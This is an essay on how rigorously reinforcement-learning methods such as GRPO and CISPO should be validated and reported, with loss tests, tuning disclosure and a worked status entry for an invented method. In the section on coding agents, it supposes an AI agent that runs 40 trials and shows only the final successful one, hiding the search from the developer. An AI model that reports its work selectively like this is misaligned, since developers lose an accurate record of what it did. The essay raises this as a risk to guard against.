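In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do small web tasks by clicking and typing. They started from a model that was already competent after supervised training, and varied the learning rate, drift penalty, seed, starting model and clipping limit across 18 GRPO runs. The starting model completed 27 of 55 test episodes (49.1%), and the best tuned model completed 29 (52.7%). The 95% interval for this gain was 0 to 10.9 percentage points.

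Broken code could explain the lack of a clear gain. To test this, Gan and colleagues looked for tasks where the starting model succeeded more often with random sampling than when it always chose its most likely action, reasoning that GRPO had something to reinforce there. On ten such tasks, the same reward, code and recipe raised success from 10 to 21 of 50 episodes, a gain of 22 percentage points with an interval from 8 to 40. Five of six configurations improved by 12 to 22 points.

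This makes a broken pipeline an unlikely explanation for the earlier result, but the gain on the first set of tasks may not have been zero. Equivalence tests on more episodes put four of the five strongest configurations within 5 points of the starting model, which rules out a large gain for those four but not a small one.

The fifth configuration had looked better, so Gan and colleagues repeated it with six training seeds. The six runs averaged 49.7%, and they attribute the earlier lead to a lucky seed. This explanation is convincing if they scored the six runs on the original 55 episodes, where the starting model got 49.1%. On the larger set, the starting model got only 44.7%, so an average of 49.7% there would be a 5-point gain.

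The 22-point gain may also be somewhat too high. It comes from the best of six configurations, on tasks chosen partly because the starting model did badly at them. If the same episodes were used to choose the tasks and to measure the gain, some of the improvement would only reflect the starting model's bad luck in those episodes. Running the final test on new episodes would settle whether the gain is overstated.

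Gan and colleagues also claim that GRPO can help only when sampling already beats the most likely action. Their results are consistent with this, but two sets of tasks are too few to establish it. GRPO raises the success rate of sampled actions, and if that rate rises from 35% to 60%, the most likely actions could improve too.

OXRL has a partial positive control for CISPO. Plain GRPO reached 58.0% in the same framework at 1.5 billion parameters, so the data, rollouts and grader evidently worked. This narrows the search to the CISPO loss, its settings and any code that only CISPO used. A full control would run OXRL's CISPO in a setup where another CISPO implementation is known to work.

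### Five levels of evidence

A framework could include a short statement of the existing evidence about each option. The five statuses below are a proposal, not an established standard.

| Status | Evidence needed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | A complete run on a small model without invalid values, its log and commit, and a sample of rollouts that someone has read | The code trains a model |
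| Passes loss tests | Losses and gradients that agree with hand calculations on a few tokens, and special cases that reduce to known methods | The code follows the formula |
| Matches a reference run | Curves and a final score inside a band from several published runs | The code behaves like an existing implementation |
| Tuned within a stated budget | Search ranges, number of trials, and selection on questions outside the final test | The score reflects a known amount of tuning |
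| Compared with a tuned baseline over repeated runs | A stated budget for each method, a number of seeds chosen in advance, every run's score, and an interval for the difference | The method beats the baseline on this model and data |

Matching a reference run validates an implementation's code, while a repeated comparison with a tuned baseline validates the claim that the method helps. A faithful copy of a useless method can pass the first test, so a paper should state which test the method has passed and not just call it "validated". A new method has no reference run to match, so it can pass the second test without passing the first.

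Loss tests take very little compute and can catch mistakes that never cause a crash. Take a CISPO token with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.1, inside the clipping range. The gradient with respect to the token's log-probability should be 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. If a programmer forgets the stop-gradient, the code also differentiates the weight, and the gradient becomes

2.2 × (1 + log π)

For a token with probability 0.05, log π is −3.0 and the gradient is −4.4, so the code would make the token less likely even though it belongs to a good response. The sign reverses in this way for every token with a probability below 0.37. A test on one common token could miss this, so the test should include a rare one. There is no evidence that OXRL has this bug.

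Other tests follow from the formula. On the first update of a batch, every ratio should equal 1 if the same engine computed both probabilities. Without clipping, the gradient should equal that of the standard policy-gradient objective with importance weights. Adding padding to a response shouldn't change its loss.

A method's tier in a framework doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is, since experimental code may have been carefully compared with alternatives and a default may have been chosen for other reasons. In June 2025, a NeMo-RL developer added a correction to the gradient of the drift penalty, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, according to Pan, the correction became standard behavior as a bug fix. Its mathematical correctness was a good reason to include it, even without a higher score.

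### Code that AI agents write

AI coding agents have made it much faster to turn a paper into a running program. An agent can write DPO and several related losses from scratch, using the original repositories as a guide, and start training a 1-billion-parameter model on a desktop machine. A second agent can review the code. In 2023, open groups spent months getting DPO to work, though most of that time went into data and settings.

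The first evidence about an implemented method is usually that its curves look right. That justifies labeling it "runs" and not much more. For example, a DPO loss can fall while the chosen responses become less likely. Hugging Face needed recorded inputs to find the difference between two versions of Adam, which they would have missed by glancing at a small model's reward curve.

Having an agent implement a method adds two risks. The agent may copy errors from existing code, such as the division by response length that Liu and colleagues found in five PPO repositories. If it also writes the tests, it may derive the expected values from its own misreading of the formula, and the tests will pass despite the error. Those values should come from a hand calculation, the original program or a person who hasn't seen the new code.

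Agents can also hide a large search. Suppose an agent launches 40 short runs, changes the settings whenever the curves look wrong, and presents only the last run. The developer sees one successful run and not the 39 before it. If the baseline ran once with default settings, the comparison is badly unequal. The program that starts each job should log it, because neither the agent's summary nor the developer's memory is a reliable record of how many runs there were.

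Coding agents also make code easier to check. An agent can write a finite-difference test, which changes a probability slightly and compares the resulting change in the loss with the computed gradient. It can also repeat both methods over ten seeds while the developer does other work. There is therefore no need to accept weaker evidence for agent-written code, which may soon be easier to test than older code was.

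### What a paper should disclose about tuning

Researchers rarely report enough about tuning for readers to judge whether a comparison was fair. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. The survey predates current tuning methods, so it doesn't show how common the problem is today.

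Six items would cover most of what a reader needs:

- The search ranges for every setting. If the best learning rate is at the edge of its range, a better one may lie outside.
- The number of trials for each method, including trials from pilot experiments and from agents.
- The selection rule, meaning which score decided the winner, on which questions and at which checkpoint.
- Failed runs, with the reason for each. Leaving them out makes a fragile method look stable.
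- The number of seeds in the final comparison, and whether the winning trial is one of them. It shouldn't be, because the researchers picked it for its high score.
- Who tuned the baseline. The new method's developers may have tuned it, run it with default settings or copied its score from another paper.

The last item matters because equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal effort. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience may have narrowed the search ranges for a familiar method, and that this experience is hard to count in its budget. The bias can also favor a new method, since its developers usually know its settings better than anyone else does.

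A comparison can still support a conclusion when the methods had unequal tuning budgets. If a new method wins after 5 trials against a baseline that had 50, tuning the new method more wouldn't reverse the result. If the new method had 50 trials and the baseline had 5, the new method's lead could come from the method, the extra tuning, or both.

### How the best score grows with the number of trials

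A single best score doesn't show how many tuning trials it took to find. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best score for each number of trials, which researchers can calculate from the search they have already run. The calculation assumes that they drew the settings at random and scored every trial on the same validation questions.

Sort the N scores from lowest to highest and call them v₁ to v_N. The estimated best score from n trials is

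E(n) = Σ vᵢ × [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ ]

The bracketed term is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn with replacement from the list. With five scores and two draws, the terms are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36.

Suppose five random trials of method A score 57, 58, 59, 60 and 61%, and five of method B score 40, 50, 56, 62 and 65%. For two trials of B, the formula gives 1.6 + 6.0 + 11.2 + 17.4 + 23.4 = 59.6%.

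| Trials | A, formula (%) | B, formula (%) | A, no repeats (%) | B, no repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 65.0 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but B is better with five. Readers couldn't tell this from a paper that reported only 61% and 65%. Dodge and colleagues found a real case in sentiment classification, where logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better than a neural network when each had fewer than about 10 trials, but worse when they had more.

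The last two columns average the best score over every possible set of n different trials. They are higher than the formula's values because the formula can draw the same poor score twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a response to the proposal, defines the target as the expected best of n fresh trials. The observed best of five trials is an unbiased estimate of that target for n = 5. The formula can never exceed the observed best and usually falls below it, so it underestimates the target on average. In the example, this bias changes which method leads at two trials. Drawing without repeats avoids the bias and is just as easy to compute.

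Neither version predicts what more than N trials would achieve, and both depend on the search ranges. If B's two worst scores came from unreasonable learning rates, a narrower range would make B look much easier to tune. The curve also reflects luck in single runs, so a final comparison on new seeds is still needed.

### Statements about single runs

A single run can be worth publishing if readers know that it is a single run. Gan and colleagues warn that "reporting the best of eighteen is itself an upward-biased statistic", and they note that their measurements of the model's internals come from single checkpoints. *CorrGRPO* compares two CISPO checkpoints and acknowledges that its mathematics doesn't assume equal numbers of training steps, so readers should check the step counts before crediting the method with any difference. Verma's book on failed and successful runs gives every number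 an evidence tag and a path to the record of the run.

Such warnings work best next to the scores they qualify. In the main table, Li marks single-seed scores with a symbol and also marks early checkpoints and failed methods. But the table lists several scores for 7-billion-parameter models with "±0.0", which a reader could take for perfect stability. The seed had no effect on those runs, so "one effective run" would have been an accurate label.

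A useful statement of a limitation identifies the conclusion it affects, as in "We trained each method once, with seed 42. The new method scored 1.2 points higher, and we don't know whether this gap would recur with other seeds." A general remark about limited compute at the end of a paper helps readers much less, especially if the abstract presents the gap as an improvement.

### A status entry for an invented method

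The entry below is for Fern, an invented variant of GRPO. Its developers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | Yes, 300 steps, log and commit published, 50 rollouts read |
| Passes loss tests | Yes, 12 hand-calculated tokens, and equals GRPO when Fern's weight is 0 |
| Matches a reference run | No reference exists for Fern. The GRPO baseline is inside the band from five published runs |
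| Search ranges | Learning rate 3e-7 to 1e-5, rollouts per prompt 8 or 16, Fern's weight 0.1 to 1 |
| Trials | 16 random trials for each method |
| Selection rule | Highest accuracy at step 300 on 1,000 problems outside the test |
| Who tuned the baseline | Fern's developers, with the same ranges for shared settings |
| Failed runs | In the search, 3 of 16 for Fern and 1 of 16 for GRPO. In the final comparison, none |
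| Final comparison | 10 new seeds per method, number chosen in advance |
| Result | Fern 62.4% (SD 1.2), GRPO 60.9% (SD 1.1), difference 1.5 points, 95% interval 0.4 to 2.6 |
| Not tested | Other model families, larger models, other tasks |

Fern has reached the highest status for this model and this data. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2²/10 + 1.1²/10) = 0.51 points, and the interval excludes zero. Some caution is still warranted because Fern failed more often during the search, although 3 failures against 1 could easily be chance. Ten final runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

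### Cost, secrecy and incentives

The obvious objection is cost. Fern needed 32 search runs and 20 final runs. At Li's figures of 2.8 processor-hours per GRPO run and $3 per hour, those 52 runs would take about 146 processor-hours and cost about $440. The same number of DPO runs would cost about $50. Most research groups can afford this, but at $100,000 per run, the full comparison would cost $5.2 million. Developers who do the search and repeats at a small size and train only once at full size should report the two results separately, and should not treat the method as validated at full size because it was validated at the small one.

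Companies may also want to keep their training recipes secret. Pan examined 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that OpenAI's report on gpt-oss gave no detail about RL methods. A company could still disclose the number of trials, seeds and failed runs without giving away its data or best settings. Outsiders couldn't check those numbers, so they would deserve less weight than a public log, but readers could see, for example, that a reported gain came from the best of 40 attempts.

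The hardest problem to solve is that researchers have little incentive to report their results fully. A researcher who reports three failed runs and a wide interval can look less successful than one who reports a single high score. Conferences can partly change this. In 2019, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required a reproducibility checklist with every submission. A checklist makes omissions visible, but researchers can tick its boxes without having run a fair comparison.

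Framework maintainers could also ask for a status entry in each pull request, but they have little time to verify it. Half of the 28 unmerged pull requests in Pan's study got no reply from anyone but the proposer. A strict evidence requirement could keep useful methods out for years. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a rule of thumb that a new algorithm should be at least three years old and have at least 200 citations, which would exclude every method in Pan's sample.

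Labeling methods by validation status is more practical than excluding them until they are validated. A framework could include a method within days, mark it as "runs" in the documentation, and raise its status when someone supplies a log or a comparison. The people proposing methods would do most of the work, and the tests could run automatically. Some proposers would overstate their evidence, so each status should link to the files that support it.
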